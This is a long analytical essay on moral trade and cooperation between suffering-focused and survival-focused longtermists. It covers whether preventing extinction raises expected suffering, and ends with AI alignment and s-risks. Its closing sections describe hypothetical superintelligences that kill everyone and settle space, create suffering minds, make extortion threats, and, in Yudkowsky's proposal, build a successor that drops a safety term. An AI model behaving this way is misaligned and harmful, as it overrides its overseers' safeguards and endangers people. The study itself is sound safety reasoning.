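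The second sort, counterfactual trust, is harder to secure. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul himself may not know. Contracts can't help, and a longer agreement makes this harder, because nobody can say what Paul would have been doing ten years later. Tomasik had noticed the same difficulty with organisations, where one side may appear to concede something it was already going to do.

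A serious weakness in the bargain over space is that each side could reasonably say the other was offering something it would have done anyway. Suffering-focused writers offered to accept humanity's survival and expansion, but many of them already opposed violence on moral grounds and doubted that extinction would reduce suffering. Most people who want humanity to survive also want its future to be humane. A public commitment can still be useful, since it makes both sides more predictable and may sway them where they were undecided, but it doesn't entitle either side to much in return.

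Paying people for restraint can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop. Rewarding people for not opposing humanity's survival would have the same flaw, because they could gain by threatening to oppose it. Ord thinks such incentives could cancel much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts they would make things worse overall, because people would stop making the offers. A trade may also harm the aims of people outside it, and Ord expects the benefits to outweigh this harm only if people of all views trade often enough.

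There had been few organised attempts at moral trade when Ord wrote. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let voters in different states swap votes, and thousands of people posted offers. A federal appeals court later upheld the practice. In 2012, the website Repledge planned to match donations to Republicans against donations to Democrats and send the money to charities instead. It closed before any such trade took place, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. Ord expected private arrangements between friends to work best, since friends can trust each other's word about what they would have done without the trade.

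Later work extends the idea to people who agree with each other but care only a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In a group of a thousand people, each person might value a dollar spent on themselves at 1 unit and a dollar anyone spends on ending factory farming at 0.01 units. Acting alone, each person keeps their dollar. If all thousand agree to give their dollar away, each gets 10 units instead of 1. If many people care about suffering but only weakly, this kind of coordination may reduce suffering more than bargains with opponents would.

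### Christiano's case against moral advocacy

If cooperation means giving up small gains that come at other people's expense, it may also limit how far people should go in promoting their own values. In April 2013, Tomasik defended such promotion in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*. Two months later, in *Against moral advocacy*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) called changing society's long-term values "unlikely to be a reasonable goal", mainly because he thought it would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

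The blog post *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes his reasoning. People can use their resources to enlarge the whole pie or their own slice. Nearly everyone would prefer a world in which people enlarged the whole pie, so each person has a reason to do so. Christiano adds that, in practice, altruists depend on the rest of the world to tolerate and support their projects, and they can get that support more easily for work that most people consider good. By this reasoning, campaigning for suffering-focused ethics is like the Emacs club working on its own booth, while making AI safe is like helping with the fair.

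Tobias Baumann replied in July 2017 with *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*. He points out that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to make total welfare as low as possible. He concludes that even pure promotion of one's own values benefits people overall unless the two value systems are completely opposed. This reply is inadequate, because what matters is whether the same effort could have done more for everyone. The Emacs and Vi clubs are not completely opposed either. An hour of work on the Emacs booth gains 15 for Emacs and loses 7.5 for Vi, which is a net benefit, yet both clubs would do better if both helped with the fair.

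Baumann more convincingly distinguishes two effects of advocacy. It can give people arguments that bring them closer to what they would believe after careful reflection, and it can also win supporters for one side. Only the second conflicts with cooperation. Tomasik similarly distinguishes open argument, which many people welcome, from methods such as deceptive images or smears. On this view, suffering-focused writers can publish their case and answer objections without wronging anyone, but they should not manipulate their readers.

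The line isn't always clear, because listeners disagree about what counts as fair persuasion. Tomasik imagines a farmer who believes in slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik concedes that persuading the farmer, even with a sound argument, would technically harm him by his own standards. He answers that any compromise would reflect how little power people with such views have. That is reassuring about slavery, but much less so for anyone who holds an unpopular view that happens to be right.

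People who exploit cooperation are also a problem for Christiano's argument. A reader of *Considerations for growing the pie* objected that the biggest winners are often those who praise growing the pie while arranging to take it for themselves. The reader proposed building protections in advance, like free software licences, which stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who built it. The post does say that groups should spend something on defending their share. But Christiano wrote that he would often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma "without a realistic hope of reciprocation", which is hard to justify by the threat of future defection and needs a different account of rational choice.

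### Superrationality

Caspar Oesterheld offered such an account in August 2017, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. He started from superrationality, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating because people who think alike will probably make the same choice. Oesterheld illustrated it with a game for 20 people who can't communicate. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. A player earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. But each player gets only $5 if everyone defects, compared with 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone cooperates.

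The players know that they were chosen because they reason in similar ways. If they were exact copies of one another, each could be sure that all the others would choose as she did, so her real options would be $38 and $5. Perfect similarity isn't necessary. Suppose that a player's decision to cooperate makes it more likely, by x, that each of the others cooperates. Cooperation then has the higher expected payoff if

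19 × $2 × x > $5

which holds when x is above about 13 percentage points.

The main objection is that a choice can't influence people who will never learn of it. Each player's decision is only evidence about what the others will do, and many decision theorists hold that a rational person should consider only what her act causes. On that view she should take the $5. Oesterheld agrees that there is no causal influence but argues that the correlation matters anyway. The rest of his argument will not persuade readers who would defect against an exact copy of themselves.

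Even those who accept superrational reasoning can't apply it straightforwardly to other people. In his section of Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Oesterheld writes that most people are probably not similar enough for it to work in most situations. We also tend to know something about how others decide, so we learn less about their choices from our own. He concludes that superrationality has few implications for how agents on Earth deal with each other. It therefore gives suffering reducers little direct reason to help people who work on extinction risk.

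Oesterheld's argument is about a much larger population. If the universe is vast enough, or if there are many universes, some distant beings probably reason about such problems exactly as we do but value different things. He imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a world already full of interesting things, but also full of misery she could easily relieve. If both reason alike, the suffering reducer's decision to help is evidence that the art lover will help too. Neither can ever return the other's help or check what she did, but the usual temptation to cheat in secret disappears, because cheating would be evidence that similar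 agents elsewhere were cheating as well.

Oesterheld proposes that all such agents cooperate fully by maximising the same weighted sum of their goals. Someone on Earth who follows this would have to work out what distant beings want, and he claims only that we can find at least weak evidence about it. If many of them value flourishing civilisations, a suffering reducer has some reason to want humanity to survive and build one, even if nobody on Earth offers anything in return. People who want humanity to expand have a stronger reason to make that expansion humane if many of these beings care mostly about preventing misery. Because we know so little about their values, he recommends promoting moral pluralism, careful reflection and ordinary cooperation on Earth, and making sure that humanity's more capable descendants can take up the question.

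## Does preventing extinction increase expected suffering? The debate since 2013

Someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering may decide to help people who want humanity to survive. That help sets back their own goal to the extent that preventing extinction increases expected future suffering. AI needs separate treatment, because an AI system that killed everyone might go on to settle space itself. A pandemic or a nuclear war would leave behind no such system, so these dangers are a clearer test of whether the two goals conflict.

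### What the case for survival assumes

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, that most of the expected value of present actions comes from their effects over millions or billions of years. If that is right, humanity's survival has astronomical expected value. The idea goes back to Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that if a nuclear war killed everyone, the loss of the last 1% of humanity would be far worse than the loss of the first 99%.

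In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew estimates how many years of human life extinction would prevent. If 10 billion people are alive at any time during the next billion years, the future contains 10^19 years of human life. A war that leaves 80 million survivors, whose descendants need a thousand years to recover, would eliminate a little under 8 × 10^12 of those years. A war that kills everyone would eliminate over a million times as many. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10^15 would then save about 9,000 years of life in expectation, compared with 630 for a donation that has a 90% chance of saving ten children from malaria.

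These sums count years of life and leave out their quality. Beckstead measured the expected lifespan of the species and Bostrom the expected number of future people, and both assumed that the lives would be worth living. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill stated this assumption openly in 2021. If 10^14 people are still to come and their lives are clearly good on average, then lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. But anyone who expects the future to be bad on balance, or who gives suffering much more weight, can get an equally large negative number from the same multiplication.

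### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that humanity survives with probability 0.8. Survival brings 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, and extinction brings neither. A moral view counts each unit of suffering w times as heavily as a unit of happiness, so it values the future at

0.8 × (100 − w)

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (100 − w). Cutting suffering by a tenth in futures where humanity survives is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × w, or 0.08w. The last column of the table shows the value of doing both.

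| w | One more point of survival | A tenth less suffering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.07 |
| 11.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 0 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | −9 | 80 | 72 |

The priority switches near w = 11, but survival becomes bad only above w = 100. Much of the disagreement about where to send money could therefore be among people who all want humanity to survive.

Doing both is good at every w, because it raises expected happiness and lowers expected suffering from 0.8 units to 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. Even someone who cares only about suffering would accept the extra percentage point of survival if it came with a cut in suffering of just over 1.2%. Moral trade between the two camps could therefore require only small concessions.

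The comparison assumes, though, that the two improvements cost the same, and nobody has good estimates of either cost. If the money that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point would cut suffering by only 1%, the switch moves up to about w = 56, and doing both becomes slightly bad at w = 1,000.

### Recovery after a catastrophe

The example also assumes that a catastrophe would end human history, but most wouldn't. Lukas Gloor examined this in a 2018 essay on what downside-focused views imply about priorities.

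Gloor separated s-risks by action, where humans or their creations cause the suffering, from s-risks by omission, where suffering exists elsewhere and nobody relieves it. Extinction rules out nearly all of the first kind, but it also stops humans from ever relieving suffering on other planets. He gave this last point little weight because the observable universe looks empty and only a civilisation firmly governed by compassionate values would send help. He concluded that downside-focused people have more to lose from space colonisation than to gain.

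That alone does not make preventing a pandemic harmful in their view, since humanity would probably recover from one and settle space later. The delay hardly matters on cosmic timescales. Gloor cited Bostrom's estimate that, for a utilitarian, a single percentage point of existential risk matters as much as a delay of more than 10 million years. Whether prevention is harmful depends on how likely people are to recover at all, and on whether the civilisation they rebuild would be better or worse than the present one.

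Gloor guessed that there was roughly an 80–93% chance that a biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay colonisation. He said he had not thought about it in much detail and was relying on conversations with people who had, especially at the Future of Humanity Institute. He inferred that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation "10-20% more likely".

That figure applies only to worlds where a catastrophe would otherwise happen, so it has to be multiplied by the chance of one. If that chance is 5%, preventing every such catastrophe would raise the probability of colonisation by between 0.35 and 1 percentage point. (The lower end uses 7%, which is 100% minus 93%.) No real project prevents all such catastrophes, so any single donation has an even smaller effect.

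The quality of a rebuilt civilisation could easily outweigh an effect of this size. Let d be the chance that people recover and settle space anyway, and let r be the suffering a rebuilt civilisation would cause there, as a multiple of what the present one would cause. Preventing the catastrophe then increases expected suffering only if

d × r < 1

This requires r to be below 1.25 at d = 0.8 and below about 1.08 at d = 0.93. Across Gloor's whole range, preventing the catastrophe therefore reduces expected suffering if a rebuilt civilisation would cause at least 25% more suffering than ours, and increases it if the rebuilt civilisation would cause less than about 8% more.

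Gloor thought it more likely than not that things would be worse the second time, though he wasn't confident. Survivors might have harsher values and live among more hostile states. They would also have less fossil fuel, so they would probably develop technology more slowly. He wondered whether this might spread power more evenly and make an AI arms race less likely. He still leaned towards thinking prevention does slightly more harm than good by downside-focused standards alone. This is very close by his own numbers, since nobody can know r to within 25%.

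Side effects matter just as much. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, d = 0.8 and r = 1, complete prevention raises expected suffering by about 1%. If the same treaties and institutions also reduced suffering by 1% in the worlds that avoid catastrophe, they would cancel this increase. Gloor thought that work against pandemics and nuclear war could promote stability, and he counted this in its favour.

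He was a little more confident that helping a collapsed civilisation recover would be harmful by these standards, if that were the project's only effect. It would add futures in which people settle space, and he expected those futures to be worse. Real projects are more complicated. Foods produced without sunlight might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, and recovery from a higher starting point may be safer. A reader of the essay replied that such foods also make collapse less likely.

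Gloor concluded overall that work on these extinction risks is unpromising for downside-focused people and may be mildly negative. He did not think they should oppose it, let alone increase the risk. In his view, morality includes respecting other people's life goals as well as caring for those who suffer, and welcoming extinction could never be compatible with that respect. He suggested treating survival as part of a fair compromise, with targeted work on s-risks to offset any harm.

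### Leaving the decision to wiser descendants

A person who is unsure about all of this might still argue for survival, because extinction would remove the choice of whether to settle space. If humanity survives, its descendants will know more than anyone does now, and they can decide against it if they conclude that it would be a mistake. Some effective altruists thought this option value so great that even a person who gives upside-focused views only a 1–20% chance of being right should make reducing extinction risk a top priority.

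Gloor replied that the option is available mainly in futures where it is least needed. If careful and altruistic people control the future and are willing to change course, humanity has already avoided most of the bad outcomes. Downside-focused people worry about futures in which something goes irreversibly wrong and nobody compassionate is in charge.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the futures in which humanity survives end up with careful rulers, whose settlement of space would cause 1 unit of suffering, and half with careless rulers, whose settlement would cause 19. The expected total is 10 units. If every careful ruler decides against settling space, the expected total falls by only 0.5 units, or 5%, because the careless rulers still settle it.

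Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), largely agree with Gloor on this point, even though they defend preventing extinction. They say the descendants would need good values, accurate forecasts, and the willingness to act on both against strong economic pressure to expand. The descendants would also have to stop every group that wanted to leave, since a single group could begin colonisation alone. In a rough model where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to refrain was worth 0.07.

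*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a master's thesis in philosophy, briefly makes the same argument, that the option exists only if our descendants are both able and motivated to change course. Another essay, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, recommends putting some effort now into improving the futures in which humanity survives, and explicitly rejects increasing extinction risk.

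The option still has some value. Gloor accepted that descendants might discover, for example, that s-risks by omission are more serious than they seem today, and that even a careful civilisation would have some risks left to reduce. He thought option value becomes an important reason to prevent extinction for someone who considers upside-focused views reasonably likely to be right. It can't settle the question on its own for someone who considers those views very unlikely.

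### Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and their critics

Option value doesn't settle the question, so one has to estimate how good or bad the future would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's world copied across space, with its people, farmed animals and wild animals. Their model gives a positive total if each animal's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but a negative total if it is weighted by the square root of that number, which gives insects and other small animals much more weight. Whether the future is good in this model therefore depends on a choice between two weighting rules that nobody knows how to justify, and they sensibly don't rely on the result.

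They put more trust in an argument about what future agents will want. A civilisation able to settle space will be good at getting what it wants. Its wishes may match what we would want after long reflection or be unrelated to it, but they are very unlikely to be the exact opposite. Many more agents will try to create happy minds than miserable ones. Most suffering would then be a side effect, for instance in minds built to do a job. A given amount of resources would produce less suffering in such minds than it would produce happiness in minds designed to be happy. The happiness created by a few agents who deliberately pursue it could therefore outweigh the suffering caused by many who are indifferent.

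Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends suffering-focused views, answered them in 2021. He pointed out that a person in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent a large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Future people may find it even harder to sympathise with artificial minds than with pigs.

He also argued that happiness and misery may not be equally easy to produce. Many longtermists believe that a really good world needs a combination of things, such as love, knowledge, freedom and variety, and is worth much less if some are missing. But intense pain alone is enough to make a world very bad. If so, most futures would miss the best outcomes, while many could still contain serious suffering. This objection doesn't depend on any special concern for suffering, and it seems to be the strongest one for people who don't hold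 suffering-focused views.

A third disagreement is about values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mostly add up good and bad lives on a single scale. DiGiovanni objected that this leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any world of perfect lives, a world with vast numbers of people in torment is better if it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. He thought it more plausible that nothing can make up for some kinds of suffering. He conceded that suffering-focused theories break other attractive principles, and concluded that people should be very uncertain about which theory is right.

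#### Who else might settle space

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, like Vinding, warn that another civilisation, evolved on Earth or elsewhere, might take humanity's place. Human descendants are more likely than such a civilisation to share our considered values, so anyone pessimistic about our descendants should be more pessimistic about the alternatives.

DiGiovanni turned this into a condition. Let p be the chance that others settle space if humans die out, and let x be how many times worse they would be. Human survival then reduces expected suffering only if

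x > 1/p

If p is 0.25, for example, the others would have to be more than four times worse than humans for human survival to reduce expected suffering. They would probably also arrive millions or billions of years later and reach a smaller part of the universe, which raises that threshold. There is very little evidence about either number. Humans have extended moral concern beyond their own tribes, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and we know of no other space-faring species to compare them with.

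DiGiovanni gave weight to the wild animals that would go on suffering on Earth after human extinction, but he thought the danger of humans spreading wildlife into space was greater. As a cautious figure, he supposed a one-in-a-million chance that humans would fill the equivalent of a million Earths with real or simulated wildlife. The expected amount is one Earth of wildlife, which is also what extinction would leave behind. On these figures, survival is worse for wild animals only if humans also leave some of the suffering on Earth in place. That seems likely, but the comparison is still much closer than "a million Earths" suggests.

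Humans could also relieve suffering they find elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that this benefit might exceed the suffering that humans would cause, assuming future agents spend 40 times as many resources on aims like ours as on opposite aims. DiGiovanni considered 10 to 1 the highest defensible ratio, and with that figure the estimate implies that humans would cause more suffering than they relieve. The estimate is weak support for either side because its direction depends on a guess about this ratio.

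#### Where the two sides end up

The best argument Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer sceptics is that most work against extinction also makes smaller catastrophes less likely, and these could leave the world with worse values and more arms races. Gloor noticed these side effects too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. DiGiovanni agreed that preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage cooperation could be promising. But he warned against using this to defend all spending on extinction risk, because projects chosen for their effect on extinction are probably not the best ones for preventing smaller catastrophes.

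The conclusion of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article is less sweeping than its title. They find that preventing extinction is good on many consequentialist views and extremely good on some. They also consider the most sceptical view they could construct, which is strongly focused on suffering, unusual and unlikely to change. On that view, they conclude, targeted work to prevent extinction is "somewhat unexciting or neutral". They suggest that people with strongly suffering-focused views would probably do better by working to improve the future directly.

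DiGiovanni gave such people much the same advice. He argued that the value of preventing extinction is not robustly positive, and that longtermists should prefer work on s-risks and on the direction civilisation takes. He also opposed any attempt to increase extinction risk, for reasons similar to other suffering-focused authors'. So his dispute with Brauner and Grosse-Holz has little effect on what a suffering-focused donor should do. It matters much more to donors with mixed or uncertain values, who have to decide how much to give to preventing extinction.

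Pilz, Bergman and colleagues later formed a red team, a group that sets out to attack a claim, and wrote a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz. One member set out the case that extinction might be the lesser evil but ended up thinking that survival is probably good. This member argued that the best and worst futures dominate the calculation, and that an advanced AI that deliberately maximises value seems much likelier than one that deliberately maximises misery. Bergman defended a form of the threshold view, on which the worst futures cannot be offset even if the best ones are likelier.

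### Risk aversion

Pettigrew's argument challenges the case for preventing extinction without giving suffering extra weight. He assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, but gives up the rule that one should maximise expected value.

His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which gives an expected total of 50. It seems reasonable for her to choose the sure 49, but doing so violates expected utility theory. Her choice is permissible under the philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility. To calculate it, one starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected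 utility. If R(p) = p^1.5, an even chance of 100 species is worth only 100 × 0.5^1.5, or about 35.

Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures and two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity. In the table, ε stands for one in ten billion.

| Future | Value | Probability now | Effect of Happy Future Fund | Effect of Quiet End Foundation |
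|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3ε | −2ε |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | almost all the rest | +2ε | −2ε |
| Extinct within a century | 10^6 | 1 in a thousand | −6ε | +6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +ε | −2ε |

The Happy Future Fund is the better choice by expected value, because it adds three times as much probability to the best future as to the worst. Moderate risk aversion reverses this. With R(x) = x^1.5, the weight on the long happy future falls from one in a million to one in a billion, while the weight on the long miserable future rises by half. A donation to the Happy Future Fund adds only 0.0045ε to the weight of the best outcome but 1.5ε to the weight of the worst. The Quiet End Foundation therefore ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. Pettigrew states the result for exponents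 above 1.5, but on his figures the Happy Future Fund ranks below doing nothing once the exponent exceeds about 1.08.

He then argues that people who don't mind risk should reach the same conclusion. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would accept the risk and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. If decisions that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the cautious, and most people are cautious, then everybody should choose as a risk-averse person would.

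Pettigrew finds the conclusion unsettling and does not claim that his argument is decisive. He considers several ways to avoid it. Art and knowledge might add more value to a good future than anything comparable would take away from a bad one, or the existence of intelligent beings might be valuable however they live. One could also reject Buchak's theory. Buchak herself drew a different conclusion from it in a 2019 lecture, arguing that someone choosing between averting extinction and improving the health of people alive today should try to avert extinction.

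Pettigrew's probabilities get less scrutiny than they should. He starts with a long happy future a thousand times likelier than a long miserable one, yet a donation to his Happy Future Fund adds only three times as much probability to the happy one. He defends this by comparing it with research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them, where the precaution creates a new threat. That worry is fair for some projects, but much less so for looking for asteroids. If the donation raised the probabilities of the two long futures in proportion to their present odds, the Fund would rank below doing nothing only at exponents above about 1.5. The argument would then apply only to quite cautious people, rather than to almost everyone who dislikes risk.

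It also assumes, as Smart's ruler did, that only outcomes matter, so anyone who recognises a right not to be killed can reject the Quiet End Foundation outright. But a problem remains for longtermists of every kind. Even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and thinks a wonderful future far more likely than a terrible one, may have good reason to worry more about the terrible one.

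### Survival or a better future: the discussion in 2025

MacAskill gave much more weight to the quality of the future in *Better Futures*, a series of essays Forethought published in 2025. He estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by how good the future would be if it does, as a share of the best possible. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best possible value, eliminating the risk of extinction would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of that value, while eliminating the shortfall would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill thinks a large shortfall is likely because the best futures are a narrow target, which a civilisation could miss through a single serious moral mistake.

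Tomasik made a similar argument in 2013. He wrote that the gap between an ordinary future and the best possible one is probably larger than the gap between an ordinary future and extinction, and he used this to defend spreading particular values. MacAskill's version reached readers who had mostly thought of longtermism as a reason to prevent extinction, and he had co-written one of the standard arguments for preventing it.

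This moves upside-focused longtermists only part of the way toward people who worry about s-risks. Doubling the number of happy people can raise a future from 10% to 20% of its potential, but it does nothing for anyone who is suffering. Gloor had explained in 2018 why downside-focused people would not prioritize such an increase. The two groups agree more readily about preventing a permanent dictatorship, or about deciding how to treat artificial minds before anyone creates them in huge numbers.

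The Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate in the same year, with a vote on whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of the futures in which humanity survives. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* saw no value in ensuring that future beings exist for their own sake. On this view, preventing extinction mainly helps the billions of people who would otherwise die, while improving the future takes priority because it could help an astronomical number of beings if humanity survives. This argument doesn't assume that the future will be bad.

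Another participant sided with preventing extinction, mostly because of a "dim view" of how much anybody can do to improve the futures in which humanity survives. This doubt also applies to s-risk work. In the invented example, it means that the money needed to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point would reduce suffering by far less than a tenth. If the reduction were small enough, even someone who weights suffering fifty times as heavily as happiness should spend the money on survival.

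## AI alignment as common ground, and its limits

A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than humans at almost everything, might kill everyone and then spread through space, because more matter and energy help with nearly any goal. In his 2018 essay on downside-focused priorities, Gloor therefore made AI an exception to his doubts about preventing extinction. Pandemics and nuclear wars set technology back, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably advance it as far as physics allows.

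Under DiGiovanni's condition, human survival reduces expected suffering if x > 1/p, where p is the chance that the AI settles space and x is how many times worse than humans it would be. For an AI that has just taken over the world, p might be 0.9, so it would have to be only about 1.1 times worse. An AI with no concern for suffering could easily be that much worse than a civilisation in which at least some people object to cruelty.

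AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both camps can, to a large extent, support it for their own reasons. But an attempt at alignment that almost succeeds could cause more suffering than one that fails completely.

### How an AI could cause suffering

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes several ways in which a superintelligence might create minds that suffer. For example, it might build robot workers or software assistants that can feel pain. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do that, so an AI might use it to guide its workers too. Humans also evolved empathy for one another, but an AI without rivals would have no need to get along with anybody.

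The workers might have no pleasures to balance their pains. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who suggested that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that needed only obedience could have a use for fear but not for joy. This is speculative, and it depends on whether software can suffer at all. If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI might accidentally create huge amounts of suffering. Suffering would be rarer if it requires a particular kind of self-model, as Metzinger has proposed.

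Gloor argued in 2018 that even a 5% chance that such minds can suffer matters a great deal, because there could be so many of them. The case for reducing extinction risk also multiplies a small probability by an enormous number, so anyone who distrusts that reasoning about extinction should also distrust it about suffering.

Another danger is what Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of minds inside a computer simulation. An AI might simulate people in such detail that they are conscious, put them in different situations to study their psychology, and then delete them. It might also simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how common other civilisations are, and so repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering.

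Conflict could be worse, because the suffering would be deliberate. An AI in a dispute with someone who cares about suffering could create miserable minds, or threaten to, to extract concessions. Sotala and Gloor treat this briefly as a form of mind crime. Gloor discussed it at greater length a year later, imagining AI systems fighting for control of the Earth or meeting an alien civilisation long afterwards. He also thought that a world of many competing AI systems might contain especially many sentient subprocesses, since each system would have to model its rivals and react to them under time pressure.

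A superintelligence that cared about suffering would avoid most of this. It could run fewer or coarser simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots. If it became powerful enough to prevent anyone else from taking over, it could also stop humans from using advanced technology for cruelty. Without such a superintelligence, competition might force people to give up what they value or lose out to those who do. For example, uploaded human minds might have to work without rest if unhappy workers turned out to be more productive.

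Whose values the AI follows still matters. One example in the 2017 paper is an AI that faithfully follows classical utilitarianism. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. At that rate, taking one extra day to design robots that can't suffer would lose almost 9 × 10^18 lives, so the AI might send out suffering robots instead. This example involves no technical failure, yet people in the two camps would judge the result differently. A compromise should require little sacrifice, because one day is a negligible part of a future that lasts billions of years, and an AI that gave some weight to other people's values would accept the delay.

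### Near misses

Sotala and Gloor's last category is the near miss, which they call flawed realisation. The table compares an AI whose goals are almost right with one whose goals are unrelated to human values.

| Source of suffering | AI with unrelated goals | AI with almost human goals |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and software assistants | May build them to suffer if that is efficient | May protect only minds that resemble human ones |
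| Simulations | May rerun evolution for research | May also create games and nature scenes with sentient creatures in them |
| Conflict | May threaten those who care about suffering | May become a target of such threats |
| Mistakes in its goals | Mostly lead to one worthless world instead of another | May fill space with minds in bad conditions |

Gloor's simplest example of such a mistake is an AI whose developers want it to make as many happy minds as possible. If the developers haven't fully understood what makes a mind happy, the AI could fill the universe with minds in conditions that don't reliably make them happy and sometimes make them miserable. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal, would have no reason to create so many minds.

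The same is true if developers settle too early on a definition of suffering. They might leave out small digital minds comparable to insects and later regret it. A paperclip maximiser would ignore those minds too, but an AI that shares human values is more likely to create them, because humans value sentient life and activity.

An AI can also accurately learn the wrong human values. Sotala and Gloor mention that people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to past values could make similar trade-offs permanent. The developers might also follow an ideology based on hatred of some group. Or they might give every living person, including a few sadists, a galaxy to run without any rules.

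Threats are a different problem because they can arise even if alignment succeeds perfectly. A hostile AI could try to influence an AI that cares about people by threatening to torture them, and it might carry out some of its threats. The aligned AI would not cause this suffering itself, but the hostile AI would have no reason to make such threats against an AI that is indifferent to people, such as a paperclip maximiser.

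Whether ordinary alignment work reduces expected suffering depends on how bad these outcomes are. Suppose that a project makes an ordinary unaligned AI 3 percentage points less likely, full success 2 points more likely and a near miss 1 point more likely. Count the suffering from an ordinary unaligned AI as 1 and the suffering after full success as 0. If n is the average suffering from a near miss, the project changes expected suffering by

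0.01n − 0.03

The project therefore does harm by suffering-focused standards only if n is greater than 3. Gloor expected most near misses to contain about as much suffering as an ordinary unaligned AI. If 99 out of 100 do, the remaining one has to be more than 201 times as bad as an ordinary unaligned AI to raise the average above 3. If the project instead adds 1 point to success and 2 to near misses, the average only has to exceed 1.5, and the remaining one has to be more than 51 times as bad.

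Nobody knows whether the worst near misses are 20 or 20,000 times as bad as an ordinary failure, so the overall effect of alignment work is very hard to estimate. In this example, that effect depends almost entirely on one failure in a hundred. A suffering-focused person would therefore probably do more good by preventing that kind of failure than by working out whether alignment research in general is beneficial.

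### Yudkowsky's proposal

*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that no small error should be able to turn an AI into a hyperexistential risk, which he defines as an AI whose effects would be worse than quickly killing everybody and filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, and his proposal doesn't depend on suffering-focused ethics.

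Suppose developers manage to write a formula V that gives a high score to everything people value and a low score to everything they dread. An AI that maximises V would be ideal, but a single added minus sign would make it maximise −V and create the worst world people can imagine. A programming error could add the minus sign, and so could a cosmic ray that flips one bit in a badly designed system. Extortionists could also use the formula, because the most effective threat is to bring about the state with the lowest score.

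An obvious remedy is to give the AI the goal

U = V + W

where W assigns an enormous penalty to something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. If the sign flips, the AI covers the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Extortionists would threaten to print them too.

Yudkowsky explains that this would not work because the AI would notice that nobody has any reason to print that string except that the AI's own goal mentions it. The best way to prevent the printing would then be to build a successor without W, which would remove the protection. Developers could instead choose an event that would happen now and then anyway, so that the AI has a reason to keep W. But they would then have to set its weight carefully, or the AI would neglect everything else to prevent the event.

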